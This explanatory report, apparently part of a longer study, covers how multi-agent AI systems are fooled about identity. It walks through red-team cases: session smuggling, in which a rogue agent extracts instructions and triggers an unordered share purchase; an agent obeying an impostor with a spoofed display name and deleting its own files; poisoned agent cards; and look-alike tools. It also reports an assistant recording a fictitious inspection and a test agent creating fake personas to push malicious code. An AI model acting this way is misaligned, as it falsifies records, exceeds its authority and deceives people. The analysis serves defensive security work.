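Many agents keep notes between sessions because a model on its own retains nothing after a conversation ends. Suppose someone tells the orchestrator that they are the finance director and asks how to file an expense claim. The orchestrator has no reason to demand proof for such a question. But if the harness then saves a note that the finance director can be reached at the sender's address, the orchestrator may read that note a month later while deciding whether to change a supplier's bank account, with no sign that nobody checked the sender's identity.

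This resembles the danger that Abbas and Xu described, in which a model's own judgment about a user's identity ends up where other agents rely on it. With memory, though, the danger arises even if the model only records what it was told, without judging who the user is.

Agents do write false information into lasting records. In one conversation published by Hashemi Rad and colleagues, a customer wanted a new sofa without returning the damaged one, which the policy allowed only after a technician's inspection. The assistant explained the steps. The customer replied as if the inspection had already happened, and the assistant shipped the sofa, recording the reason as "technician total-loss determination". No technician had visited, but any person or agent who later reads the order will see a record of an inspection.

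Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Boiling the Frog*, tested lasting changes on a larger scale. Their agents work in an office folder that persists for up to 20 turns and contains files such as procedures and access records. The user starts with harmless edits and later makes a risky request. The attack counts as a success only if a file ends up in a state the researchers defined as unsafe. Across nine models, the attack succeeded in 44.4% of cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest, at 92.9%. The overall rate does not show that the harmless edits helped, because the models might have made the same risky changes without them.

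Bisconti and colleagues suggest that a model with persistent memory may treat a risky instruction as a continuation of earlier legitimate work. They scored the unsafe file but not what a later agent does after reading it. Their results and the sofa case support the claim that agents will store things they should not. The further claim that a later agent would take a stored false identity as fact and act on it is an inference from how these systems handle text.

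### Good conduct, earned and spent

The last row of the shop table comes from an experiment on earlier good conduct, in which the customer completes an unrelated, permitted task before the attack in the same conversation. In one example, the customer has a registered person added to an order for pickup, then asks for a gift card's balance to go to a new email address. Completing the first task does not authorize the second, but Mistral Large 3 carried out both.

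The failure rate rose for all six assistants. Claude Opus 4.8 had one of the smaller increases, from 28.2% to 42.2%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the largest, from 42.5% to 66.0%. Hashemi Rad and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations, that the extra messages alone caused the rise and that the assistants had lost track of the rules. To test the first, they spread the original attack over about as many messages without the harmless task. Across two assistants, the failure rate was 39.9%, against 57.2% with the task. To test the second, they sent another pair of assistants the whole policy again just before the attack, which did not help (51.3% with the reminder, 50.4% without).

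The paper concludes that the harmless task builds trust and rapport. This is the best available evidence that behaving well at first helps an attacker, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Without the harmless task, more than half of the failures (22.0 of the 39.3 points) were cases in which the assistant broke no rule but failed to complete the permitted remedy. The paper gives no such breakdown for conversations with the harmless task, so some of the 17-point rise in failures may come from uncompleted remedies rather than misplaced trust. The simulated customer also openly exploits the rapport from the first task, so the attack itself differs slightly between the two conditions.

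The rise also varied widely between scenarios. With the 17 scenarios weighted equally, about three-quarters of it came from four disputes over compensation: a promotional credit, a trade-in, a missing item and damaged furniture. The average rise was about 8 points in the six scenarios about control of an account or access to its orders and records, which are closer to what an impostor wants. There was no rise for changing the phone number used to recover an account. In the published examples the customer owns the account, so these conversations test how far an agent trusts a known person, not whether it can be persuaded to accept an impostor.

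### Why a good record should not authorise a large request

Some systems make trust explicit by keeping a score for each agent or user. A simple formula for this, the beta reputation score, counts good and bad acts:

trust = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

A stranger starts with a score of 0.5. After eight good acts the score is 9/10, or 0.90. If the ninth act is a betrayal, the score falls to 9/11, or about 0.82. An honest newcomer with three good acts and no bad ones has only 0.80. So if the company lets anyone with a score of at least 0.80 change bank details, an impostor who has just diverted a $48,000 invoice can still change the bank details on the next one.

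The formula estimates the chance that the next act will be good, assuming that this chance is the same every time. That assumption is reasonable for a colleague who makes occasional mistakes, but not for an impostor, who chooses when to cheat. The real finance director and a patient impostor would both ask eight harmless questions, so the questions don't help tell them apart. If one in fifty people using the director's name is an impostor, then one in fifty of those who have asked eight harmless questions is too.

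Even at face value, 0.90 is far too low for the payment, because it implies a 10% chance of betrayal and the earlier calculation for this invoice allowed only about one in 2,400. Under the formula, it takes about 2,400 good acts in a row to reach the required level of trust, but a program could send 2,400 harmless questions in an afternoon.

The company could weight each act by the money at stake, but the fraud would then ruin the impostor's score only after the money was gone. Keeping a separate score for each kind of action is better, because answering any number of questions would leave the score for changing bank details at 0.5. But the company would then need some other reason to allow anyone's first change of bank details, even an honest person's, because the score could not justify it.

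### Session smuggling between agents

Agents can win each other's trust in the same way. In October 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attack it calls agent session smuggling. The attack uses the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, a standard that lets agents from different organisations find each other and cooperate. Two agents using A2A can hold a conversation in which each remembers the earlier messages. The malicious agent receives a request from the other agent and sends it extra messages before returning the expected answer.

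Unit 42 built two demonstrations with a financial assistant that consults a malicious research assistant. In the first, a user asked for news about the AI market. The research assistant replied with a series of apparently harmless clarifying questions, and the financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, a description of its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the second, the research assistant added its own processing requirements, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had never ordered. The attacker had to know which tools the financial assistant had, which the first demonstration revealed. In both cases the user received the news summary as normal, and an ordinary chat window would have shown nothing else.

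The research assistant took on a role it had not been given by issuing orders when its job was to answer. This is not impersonation in the narrow sense, because it used its own name throughout, but an impostor using someone else's name could issue orders in the same way. Unit 42 therefore recommends that agents present signed credentials, but acknowledges that these do not stop a trusted agent that has been compromised.

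The demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but Unit 42 gives no success rates and had not seen the attack in use. It also did not try having the research assistant ask for everything in one message. The financial assistant might have handed over its instructions at the first request, so Unit 42's claim that a rogue agent can "build a false sense of trust" over several exchanges is untested.

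### Trust built over weeks

All these conversations were short. The shop customers who began with a harmless task sent about 11 messages, the office sequences had at most 20 turns, and each smuggling attack happened within a single session. Xu and colleagues suppose that an impostor could win an agent's trust over weeks, but this remains conjecture.

Winning trust over many messages works less obviously on agents than on people. A clerk who has exchanged friendly emails with a supposed director for a month will remember them, but an agent that keeps nothing between sessions starts each one without that history. Earlier messages can affect later sessions only through what the harness saves, such as notes, summaries, scores or old messages. The company running the agent can therefore limit the danger by controlling what goes into that store and recording where each entry came from.

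Agents may also do the impersonating. In August 2026 the press reported on a security test at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. The institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and in one run an agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. In a statement quoted by the legal news service Out-Law, the institute described the agent "creating fake online identities" and using them to pressure the project to approve the code. According to SC Media UK's *AI agent creates fake personas, plants malware during UK security test*, the institute had deliberately switched off the model's safety classifiers and given it internet access. Because the agent invented people to influence other people, the incident is not evidence that agents gradually come to trust an impostor.

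## Changeable names and unsigned agent cards

An agent learns who sent a message partly from the message and partly from what the harness adds to it. If the harness adds a name that anyone can adopt, even a model with perfect judgement can attribute the message to the wrong sender.

Most messaging services give every account a display name and a user ID. The display name appears beside a person's messages. Its holder can change it, and two accounts can often have the same one. The service assigns the user ID, an account number that stays the same for the life of the account. People normally see only the display name, but software can read both.

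Suppose a temporary clerk changes his display name on the company's chat service to the finance director's and asks the orchestrator for the payroll file. He has logged in with his own password, so the service records the message as coming from his account. The impersonation works only if the harness or the model relies on the display name instead of the account ID.

### The same false name in two channels

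*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checked the number in one conversation but relied on the name in the next. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of agents misbehave. The agents ran in OpenClaw, an open-source harness that connects a model to chat services, stored memory and a computer's command line. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and controlled its permissions. In the eighth case study, the target was Ash, which ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and had an owner called Chris. People spoke to Ash through the chat service Discord.

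A researcher who was not the owner repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash treated the requests as suspicious, refused them, and directed the researcher to Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account number did not match the new name and refused again.

Next the researcher, still using the false name, opened a new private channel with Ash, where it had no access to the earlier conversation or its suspicions about the account. Ash accepted the researcher as its owner based on the display name and the tone of the messages, without further checks, and began carrying out privileged requests. The researcher had it delete the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of interactions with people. The researcher also changed the agent's name and gave someone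 else administrative access by adding new instructions.

The paper is inconsistent about what Ash did. Its summary reports that Ash complied with an order to shut the system down, but the published screenshot shows Ash only preparing to do so. The main text describes the files as deleted, while a caption describes them as modified. In either case, the impostor changed the files that specify whom the agent should obey. OpenClaw loads those files into the model's input on every turn, so such a change would persist after the conversation ended.

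In the first channel, Ash could compare the account number with one it had just seen, but in the second it apparently had nothing to compare it with. Shapira and colleagues therefore suggest writing the owner's permanent number into the agent's standing instructions, so that the agent has it in every channel. This would help, but the model would still have to make the comparison. Agents in KC-Bench often missed such mismatches, so code in the harness should do the comparison instead. The researchers also warn that the remedy is specific to Discord, since an agent working across many services may not find a stable identifier on all of them.

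This is one attack on one agent, and the paper describes no control in which the researcher made the same requests in a new private channel under their own name. Such a control would be useful because agents elsewhere in the study obeyed people who were not their owners, and some of the difference between the two channels may come from the lost history rather than the false name.

### Approved-sender lists in OpenClaw

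In that case the model judged who was speaking. OpenClaw can also check senders in code before the model reads anything. Each messaging service has an adapter, software that receives messages and passes on only those from people on an approved list.

Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) found in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* that the lists often relied on the wrong identifier, which made them less safe than they should have been. They classified 470 security advisories (formal reports of flaws) filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Of these, 119 concerned the layer that receives outside messages. One recurring root cause they identified was that adapters decided who had access by using identity fields that the sender could change.

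For example, the person responsible for the company's orchestrator enters the finance director's name in the list. When a message arrives, the adapter reads the sender's display name, finds it in the list and lets the message through. Any other account that adopts the name will also get through every time, without having to persuade a model.

The software should store the permanent account number in the list, compare only that number, and keep the display name for people to read. If an administrator prefers to type a name, the software can look up the number once, ask the administrator to confirm the account, and save the number. Comparing numbers also protects the company when the finance director gives up a username and a stranger takes it.

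OpenClaw had 15 adapters, each with its own version of the check, so fixing one did not fix the others. Suwansathit and colleagues see the same weakness throughout the software, which handles trust separately in each part instead of through a common policy.

The figure of 119 is an upper limit for flaws of this type, because the same layer also verifies automatic notices from messaging services and assigns messages to sessions. Only 11 advisories concerned the text the model reads, and only one concerned communication between agents. These low counts do not show that deceiving the model is rare, because people file advisories mainly for faults a programmer can fix, and an advisory records a weakness whether or not anyone has exploited it.

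### How one agent finds another under A2A

A chat service can give every employee a permanent number because it runs all the accounts. Agents from different companies often share no such service. The A2A protocol, which Google introduced in April 2025 and the Linux Foundation now governs, relies on agent cards instead. The company that runs an agent (the provider) publishes the agent's card at a standard address on the company's website.

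According to *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026), version 1.0 of the protocol defines 14 fields for an agent card. Eight are mandatory, including the agent's name, description and list of skills, all written in ordinary language. The provider's name, login requirements and signature are optional.

Suppose the company's orchestrator wants a supplier's invoicing agent to confirm the supplier's new bank details. The process has five steps:

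1. The orchestrator obtains the web address of one or more cards. A2A does not specify where the address comes from, so it may come from the user, a registry of agents or the orchestrator's own settings.
2. The orchestrator fetches the cards, and the harness puts their descriptions into the model's input.
3. The model compares the descriptions with the task and chooses an agent.
4. The orchestrator goes to the service address on the chosen card and logs in by the method listed there, if there is one.
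5. The orchestrator sends the task and any data it requires. The other agent does the work out of sight and returns a result, sometimes after asking for more information or another login.

In step 3, the orchestrator chooses an agent based on text the agent's provider wrote, before contacting it. The login in step 4 identifies the orchestrator to the agent but doesn't verify that the agent has the skills listed on its card.

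### Where a false card enters

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues consider two ways for an attacker to control a card. The easier is to register a domain and publish a card there. An impostor could choose a domain that resembles the supplier's and copy the supplier's name and description. The attacker must then get the false address to the orchestrator in step 1, for example through a registry that anyone can join.

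The other way is to break into the supplier's real website and replace its card. The researchers consider this more serious because the attacker benefits from any trust the company already has in the supplier. If someone at the company checked the supplier's card in March and added its address to an approved list, the orchestrator will fetch the attacker's version from the same address in April.

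Another case in *Agents of Chaos* shows that an agent can keep trusting a link after the linked document changes. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its chat server and to store in memory a link to the document, which the researcher could edit. The researcher later added a list of banned members and asked Ash to enforce it, and Ash removed people from the server, including other researchers.

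An attacker who controls an agent's card can also change only the service address. The orchestrator then chooses the agent for its genuine description but sends the task to the new address. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues cite an experiment by Deshmukh and colleagues in which altered cards redirected orchestrators to attacker-controlled addresses.

### What a signature on a card proves

A provider can sign its card with a secret key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key issued the card and that nobody has altered it since. If the orchestrator already has a reliable record of which key belongs to the supplier, it can reject a card that a stranger published under the supplier's name. It can also reject a card that an intruder altered on the supplier's website, unless the intruder also stole the key.

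But a valid signature does not show that the statements in the card are true. Suppose an attacker sets up a business under its own name, offers an agent that claims to check suppliers' bank details, and signs the card with its own key. The signature is valid, so the orchestrator can identify who wrote the description, but it has no more evidence than before that the agent checks anything. The attestation defence in TrustFork likewise did not test whether the displayed label was accurate.

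Checking a signature can expose a forged card, because the card's stated origin is false. The check can't catch a misleading card, which does come from the provider it names but has false contents. For that, the orchestrator needs evidence from someone other than the provider, such as an auditor's report or the results of earlier work.

Since signatures are optional in A2A, an orchestrator that requires them may have to turn away honest agents. In *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) tested a different system, the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), in which message signatures are also optional. Configurations that did not enforce signatures allowed tampering and data theft. They assessed A2A only from the published literature, so their experiments do not measure its security.

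### Flaws that remain when everyone follows the rules

In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested whether A2A would be safe if everyone used all of its optional protections. They used a language model, with human checks between stages, to convert the protocol's written specification into 929 formal statements. From these they built a finite-state machine, which lists the situations an interaction can be in (37 states) and the events that lead from one to another (76 transitions). They then searched it for harmful sequences and tried to refute each one they found.

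A finding counted as a vulnerability only if fully compliant parties could carry out a sequence of steps that violated a security goal in the specification, and a missing safeguard would have prevented the violation. The attacker in this analysis logs in correctly, sends only valid messages and cannot break encryption. Every optional protection is on, including signed cards.

Lotfi and colleagues found 11 vulnerabilities under these conditions. One is that cards can be misleading, because providers describe their own agents' skills and the protocol has no way to verify the descriptions. A rogue agent can advertise a skill it lacks, receive confidential data and return invented results without causing an error.

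A2A establishes identity separately for each connection, which creates another vulnerability when a request passes through several agents. If the finance director's request goes from the orchestrator to a second agent and then to a third, the third can verify that the second contacted it, but not that the finance director made the request. A malicious agent in the middle could therefore lie about whom it is acting for. It could also collect the login details that other agents send through it, the harm that Lotfi and colleagues emphasise.

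A third problem is that A2A groups related messages under an identifier but does not tie that identifier to the client that started the conversation. Another client with a valid login can use it to add tasks, read information that has built up in the conversation, and influence later replies. This differs from Unit 42's session smuggling, in which the rogue agent was already a party to the conversation.

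Measured against a manual review by experts, the method had a precision of 73.3%, so about a quarter of the flaws it reported were false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of real flaws found, was 84.6%. These figures are consistent with 15 reported flaws, including all 11 that the experts recognized as real. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification without the state machine, it proposed nine attacks over two runs, none of them valid.

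The researchers analyzed the specification and did not test particular products. A developer can add safeguards that A2A does not require, such as letting only the client that opened a conversation add to it. But a company cannot assume that a supplier's agent has such safeguards just because it complies with the protocol. Lotfi and colleagues consider the flaws in delegation and conversations the two most severe. They reported both to the project's maintainers and are working with them on changes to the specification.

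### Screening cards before use

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues instead built a system, SecCard, that inspects the contents of a card before the orchestrator acts on it. SecCard first checks whether the card has the correct format. It then uses fixed rules to look for suspicious words and structure, and asks a language model to judge whether the card's meaning and apparent intent are consistent.

They probed 36.1 million internet domains for real cards and found 310, about one per 116,000 domains. Public use of A2A was evidently still rare, although this search would miss agents that companies use only internally. Two people labelled the cards for signs of manipulation and agreed on 96.8% of them.

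The researchers used these cards and earlier work on prompt injection to define ten types of manipulation, which fall into three groups:

- **Influencing the choice.** The attacker plants commands to the orchestrator, boasts of accuracy that nobody has measured, or asks the model doing the screening for a favourable verdict.
- **Misrepresenting the agent.** The attacker advertises false skills, lists skills that are harmless alone but dangerous together, or offers something unrelated to the agent's stated purpose, such as cryptocurrency transactions from a weather assistant.
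- **Avoiding inspection.** The attacker buries an instruction in irrelevant text, for example, or disguises it with characters that look like ordinary letters.

They then built two sets of test cards. The first had 660 cards, made by inserting attacks into real cards and adding matched harmless versions. With the best-performing language model as judge, SecCard caught 97.0% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the harmless cards. The second set had 260 invented cards covering all ten types of manipulation. SecCard caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of these attacks, depending on which of nine language models was the judge.

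Even the low rate of false alarms could be inconvenient. If one card in a hundred were malicious, then in a batch of 10,000 the best judge would flag about 97 of the 100 malicious cards and about 168 honest ones. A company could accept that if a person reviewed the flagged cards, but an orchestrator that automatically rejected them would exclude more honest agents than malicious ones.

A more basic limit is that the judge receives only the card. It can detect a planted command or an absurd combination of skills. But if an impostor copied the supplier's own card to a similar domain and changed the service address to match, the judge would have little reason to reject it. To catch that forgery, the orchestrator must check the card against the supplier's real address or key.

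Li and colleagues' *A2ASecBench* tests systems that use A2A. According to Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, its six classes of attack cover the whole interaction, from finding an agent to completing the task. Two of them use the agent card. Card spoofing presents a false card, and capability cloaking disguises what an agent can do. The benchmark measures whether a system withstands these attacks, whereas SecCard tries to stop a bad card before the system uses it.

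### Look-alike names under the Model Context Protocol

Similar confusion can occur when an agent looks for a tool. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a harness connects to one or more servers, each of which offers named tools. If two servers offer tools with the same name, the harness needs a rule for choosing between them, such as taking the first match.

Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, point out that MCP does not require the harness to verify which provider a tool belongs to before running it. Even if the model in a payments agent requests the correct tool, the harness could run an attacker's tool of the same name. The researchers treat this as a falsifiable claim. Their test connects several servers at once and counts how often the wrong provider's tool runs under different rules for resolving names.

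A look-alike server name creates the confusion earlier, when someone chooses which server to connect. An attacker might publish a server whose name differs from the supplier's by a hyphen, or by a letter from another alphabet that looks the same. Software that compares the names character by character will find the difference, but an employee choosing from a list may miss it, and so may a model. Once the harness has connected the false server, the attacker can also write its tool descriptions, and Zhang and colleagues found GPT-5 vulnerable to instructions planted there.

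A company can guard against both problems by recording the exact address of each approved server and labelling every tool with the server it comes from. Lotfi and colleagues note that a November 2025 revision of MCP added support for server identity. Like signed agent cards, this support helps only if the harness uses it.

### Bots that use the names of AI agents

A program that visits a website usually identifies itself with a short text called a user-agent string. As with a display name, whoever runs the program can write anything there. TechIntelPro, reporting on data from the security company DataDome, warns that a site that admits known AI agents based on this text alone will also admit anyone who copies it.

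Attackers have done this outside the laboratory. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports findings from Cequence, a company that sells protection against automated traffic. During one week in October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits from bots using the name of a popular consumer AI agent. All the visits went to the sign-in page, where the bots tried stolen usernames and passwords in bulk, a practice called credential stuffing.

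This traffic was about one and a half times as large as all the genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week. A site that measured AI traffic by displayed name would have gotten badly distorted figures. However, all of the false agent's visits returned errors, so the case shows that attackers use this disguise but not that it got them into any accounts.

Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* describes a separate case, in which one actor posed as 32 AI bots to search for credentials. *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials* (Ahmed, 2026) describes what appears to be the same operation. The scanner used the names of OpenAI's and Claude's web crawlers, among others, and looked for passwords, private keys and cloud settings that website owners had left exposed.

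Genuine agents can also appear under a misleading name. Pogorelec describes automated traffic that reached a telecommunications company's website in September, a day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent. The traffic identified itself as an ordinary desktop browser while it signed in to customers' accounts, completed the extra login checks, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts. Cequence recognised it when a new version of the browser came out. Customers took about two weeks to adopt the update, but the share of this traffic using the new version rose from almost none to about 98% in 48 hours, as if one operator had updated a fleet of machines. Cequence judged the traffic harmless, and the site kept allowing it.

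A website therefore cannot solve the problem by rejecting every agent that fails to prove its identity. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions contained no verified identity, according to data from the security company Arkose Labs for July to September 2026. All these figures come from companies that sell bot defences and cover traffic to their own customers, so they may not represent the web as a whole. They also depend on how each company decides which visits are legitimate.

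### BluePhishing and the approval of a false agent

Unlike the marketplace bots, which had only a false name, the attacker in *BluePhishing*, described by the security company Proofpoint in November 2026, obtains a genuine identity by getting a person to approve it. The attack concerns Microsoft Entra, a system that many organisations use to manage logins. Entra can give each AI agent its own identity. Developers create these identities from a template called a blueprint, which sets the agents' permissions and may belong to an outside company.

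Antipov (2026) explains the attack in *250 агентов в облаке, и все с чужими правами*, a Russian news report on the research. The attacker prepares a blueprint in their own cloud account and sends someone at the target company a link to Microsoft's real approval page. If that person approves, Entra adds an entry for the blueprint to the company's system and automatically allows the blueprint to create agent identities there. The attacker can then create an agent inside the company and obtain a token that gives it access. One approval can lead to up to 250 such identities.

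The attacker needs the company's identifier in Microsoft's cloud and details of an employee to name as responsible for the agent, but does not need to steal a password. According to Proofpoint, an outsider can find such identifiers without breaking in. An administrator who approves the agents can grant them permissions for the whole organisation, while an ordinary employee can share only their own. In its experiment, Proofpoint used an agent to read information about the company's users and groups.

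Here the software correctly identifies the agent as belonging to a blueprint the company approved, so a check of its credentials would succeed. The person who approved the blueprint made the mistake, by trusting one that came from a stranger. The genuine Microsoft page may make the request more convincing, although it proves only that Microsoft is processing the approval, not who made the blueprint.

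The company may also have trouble seeing what it has approved. According to Microsoft's documentation, administrators can review a list of the access a blueprint requires before they consent. But agents can also inherit permissions from their blueprint, and in Proofpoint's tests the inherited user permissions did not appear in Entra or in Microsoft Graph, the interface through which software reads this information. The company also could not revoke the blueprint's specific permission to create agents, although it could control the original consent.

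Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) warns that an attacker who can add a credential to a provider's blueprint can reach every agent created from it, in any organisation where those agents operate. As with a supplier's stolen agent card, customers would be exposed even if the provider was honest and they had checked it carefully.

Proofpoint recommends that companies restrict who can approve outside blueprints, check what permissions those blueprints request, and watch the logs for newly created agents. Microsoft planned to let ordinary Entra users create blueprints by default from November 2026, and Antipov notes that this could give attackers more opportunities. Proofpoint told Microsoft about the attack before publishing it and had no evidence that anyone had used it outside the experiment.

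In the marketplace attack, criminals used an agent's name to approach a website, and in BluePhishing, researchers demonstrated how to add a false agent to a company's system. Neither is a confirmed case of a company's own agent carrying out an order for an impostor. Ash did act for an impostor, but in a test its operators had arranged. A real case could be hard to recognise afterwards, because the logs might show only an authorised agent doing its usual work at the request of "the finance director". To discover the fraud, the company would need a record of the account number behind that name.

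## Proving identity with credentials and signed messages

Agents from different companies usually have no common service to confirm their identities, but they can prove who they are with cryptographic keys. Ordinary software in the harness can then check the sender before a model reads the message.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

To identify itself to others, a program generates a key pair, which consists of a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The program calculates a signature from a message and the private key, then sends the signature with the message. The recipient can check the signature with the public key.

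A toy version of RSA, a long-established signature method, shows the arithmetic. Suppose the public key is the pair (3, 33) and the private key is the pair (7, 33). To sign the message 4, the sender raises it to the 7th power and keeps the remainder after division by 33:

4⁷ = 16,384 = 496 × 33 + 16, so the signature is 16.

The recipient raises the signature to the 3rd power and does the same:

16³ = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4, which gives back the message 4.

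If an attacker changed the message to 5 in transit, the recipient's calculation would still give 4, and the mismatch would reveal the change. With a number as small as 33, anyone can work out the private key from the public one. Real systems use far larger numbers and sign a short digest of the message. Their security depends on the assumption that nobody can find the private key, or forge a signature without it, in a practical amount of time.

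A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact message, but not who that was. In a certificate, an issuer the recipient already trusts signs a statement that a particular public key belongs to a named party. A payments agent that has the issuer's public key can therefore recognise an orchestrator it has never dealt with.

Certificates are not secret, so an impostor can copy one. In a mutual login, each program sends its certificate and signs fresh random data with the matching private key, which an impostor who has only copied the certificate does not have. The signed data should also identify the connection or the intended recipient. Otherwise, an impostor could forward the payments agent's random data to the real orchestrator and pass off the signed answer as its own.

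### One authenticated request

Suppose the real finance director wants to change the bank account listed for a supplier before the company pays a $48,000 invoice. The director gives the job to the orchestrator, which has to prove to the payments agent that the order is genuine. The company can use OAuth, a family of standards that lets a person give a program limited access to a service without revealing a password. The program presents a token, usually a signed set of statements about who may do what. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, specifies how a program can trade one token for another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published it as RFC 8693.

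With some additional protections, the request could work as follows:

1. The director logs in on the company's own login page, and the login service issues a token that identifies the director.
2. The orchestrator sends this token to the company's authorisation server, along with a token that identifies the orchestrator.
3. The server checks both tokens and whether this orchestrator may act for this director. It then issues a new token with both identities, the intended recipient, the permitted action and an expiry time, and ties the token to the orchestrator's key.
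4. The orchestrator writes the order, adds a number it has never used before, and signs the whole message. It sends this with the token and proof that it holds the key.
5. The payments agent's harness checks everything and passes the order to the model only if every check succeeds.

Each element stops a different imposture.

| Element | Who it stops | Who can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Director's login | A clerk who adopts the director's display name | Someone who has stolen the director's login |
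| Both identities in the token | Another agent that claims to act for the director | An orchestrator that misreports what the director wants |
| Intended recipient | A supplier's agent that receives a token and tries it on the payments agent | Someone who misuses the token at the right recipient |
| Expiry time | Someone who finds an old token in a log | Someone who uses the token before it expires |
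| Proof of holding the key | Someone who has copied a current token | Someone who has also stolen the key |
| Signature over the message | Someone who changes the account number in transit | Someone who supplied a false number before the orchestrator signed |
| One-time number | Someone who resends a genuine order | Someone who signs a new order with a stolen key |

Many systems omit some of these elements. The token-exchange standard leaves proof of possession and token signing up to the company that deploys it. The company may even let unidentified programs request tokens, although Jones and colleagues warn that anyone with a stolen token could then exchange it for others.

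NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by the US standards agency, criticises the common practice of giving agents long-lived API keys, which act as passwords for programs. Such a key works for anyone who has it, as does a bearer token, which requires no proof of possession, so neither proves identity. NIST recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), a standard in which the sender signs details of each request with a key tied to the token. The DPoP signature covers the request's web address and type but not its contents, so the company needs a separate signature to protect the account number.

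The first step also depends on the director using the real login page. NIST points out that an agent can ask a person for more information during a task and could request a password this way. With that password, the agent could log in as the director, and the authorisation server would receive no indication that an agent was involved.

### Impersonation and delegation in OAuth

In the token-exchange standard, "impersonation" is an authorised arrangement rather than an attack. The orchestrator receives a token that identifies only the director, so the orchestrator is "indistinguishable" from the director to the payments agent. The server can still limit how long the token lasts and what it permits.

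Under delegation, the orchestrator keeps its own identity. The token lists the director, whose authority is being used, as its subject and the orchestrator, which is using that authority, as its actor. To get such a token, the orchestrator has to submit evidence of both identities. If it submits only the director's token, the server can issue only an impersonation token. Even if it submits evidence of both, whether the new token includes both identities depends on the server's policy.

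Suppose the orchestrator changes the bank account because of a passage planted in an invoice. Under impersonation, the payments log shows that the finance director changed the account, so investigators can't tell whether the director or an agent made the request. Under delegation, the log shows that the orchestrator made the change on the director's behalf, but not whether the director wanted it. In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) observe that existing audit records often capture isolated events without consistently linking them to the user's intent or to changes in authorisation.

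Delegation also allows finer permissions. The company could let the director change bank details directly but allow an agent acting for the director only to propose changes. Under impersonation, the payments agent cannot apply this rule because requests from the director and the agent look the same. For the same reason, it cannot block a misbehaving orchestrator without also blocking the director.

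Many companies have neither arrangement. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, and the rest let them use people's credentials. If agents routinely log in as the finance director, an impostor with the director's password will look like another agent.

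### Authority along a chain of agents

Suppose the orchestrator asks a second agent to prepare the change, and that agent calls the payments agent. If the second agent uses only its own credentials, its call doesn't carry the director's identity, which is the weakness Lotfi and colleagues found in A2A. Token exchange can preserve that identity by having the server issue a token at each step that keeps the director as its subject and lists the latest agent as the current actor, followed by the earlier agents in order.

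However, the standard allows the recipient to consider only the token's main statements and the current actor when deciding whether to allow a request. Earlier actors are listed only for information. If an untrusted supplier's agent handled an order two steps earlier, the payments agent's ordinary permission check therefore can't reject the order for that reason, although an investigator could find this out afterwards.

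Authority can also grow along the chain. To prevent this, each agent should pass on no more than it received. If S₀ is the set of actions the director permits and S₁, S₂ and so on are the sets that successive agents receive, then

S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂ ⊇ …

The token-exchange standard lets a server issue a narrower token at each step but leaves the policy to the company. Even a single request can widen access too far, because a token covers every requested action at every requested service. If the orchestrator needs to read payroll data and change payment details, one token for both would also let it change payroll data and read payment details. Requesting two separate tokens would avoid this.

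Cancelling authority is difficult too. The standard creates no lasting link between the token that an agent hands in and the one it gets back. If the company discovers that someone has stolen the director's login and cancels the original token, the tokens derived from it may keep working until they expire, unless the company has built its own way to cancel them. The standard's examples include a token that lasts a minute and one that lasts an hour, which is long enough to redirect a payment.

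Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles a single delegation well, but that no deployed standard can verify a chain of them. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) notes that existing specifications also lack something more basic, a consistent way to represent the actor across token types. Two companies could both use OAuth correctly and still be unable to read each other's delegation records.

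### Workloads, organisations and self-issued identifiers

An agent needs initial proof of identity before it can ask for tokens. SPIFFE, a standard for identifying programs inside an organisation, supplies that proof for a workload (a running program). According to an IETF (2026) draft on agent login, a SPIFFE identifier consists of a trust domain, such as the company, and a path that identifies the workload within it. Software such as SPIRE inspects the running program and issues it a short-lived certificate or token, so nobody has to store a permanent password in the agent's settings.

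SPIFFE can distinguish the company's real orchestrator from an impostor's program. However, Otsuka and colleagues emphasise that it identifies the running program but does not show what the program will do. SPIFFE also leaves permissions to other systems.

People usually log in through their organisation. OpenID Connect adds identity to OAuth by letting a login service issue a signed statement about who the user is. This suits the finance director, whom the company already knows and whose account it can close. It is harder to use between companies, because each must decide whether to trust the other's login service, and they must agree on what its statements mean.

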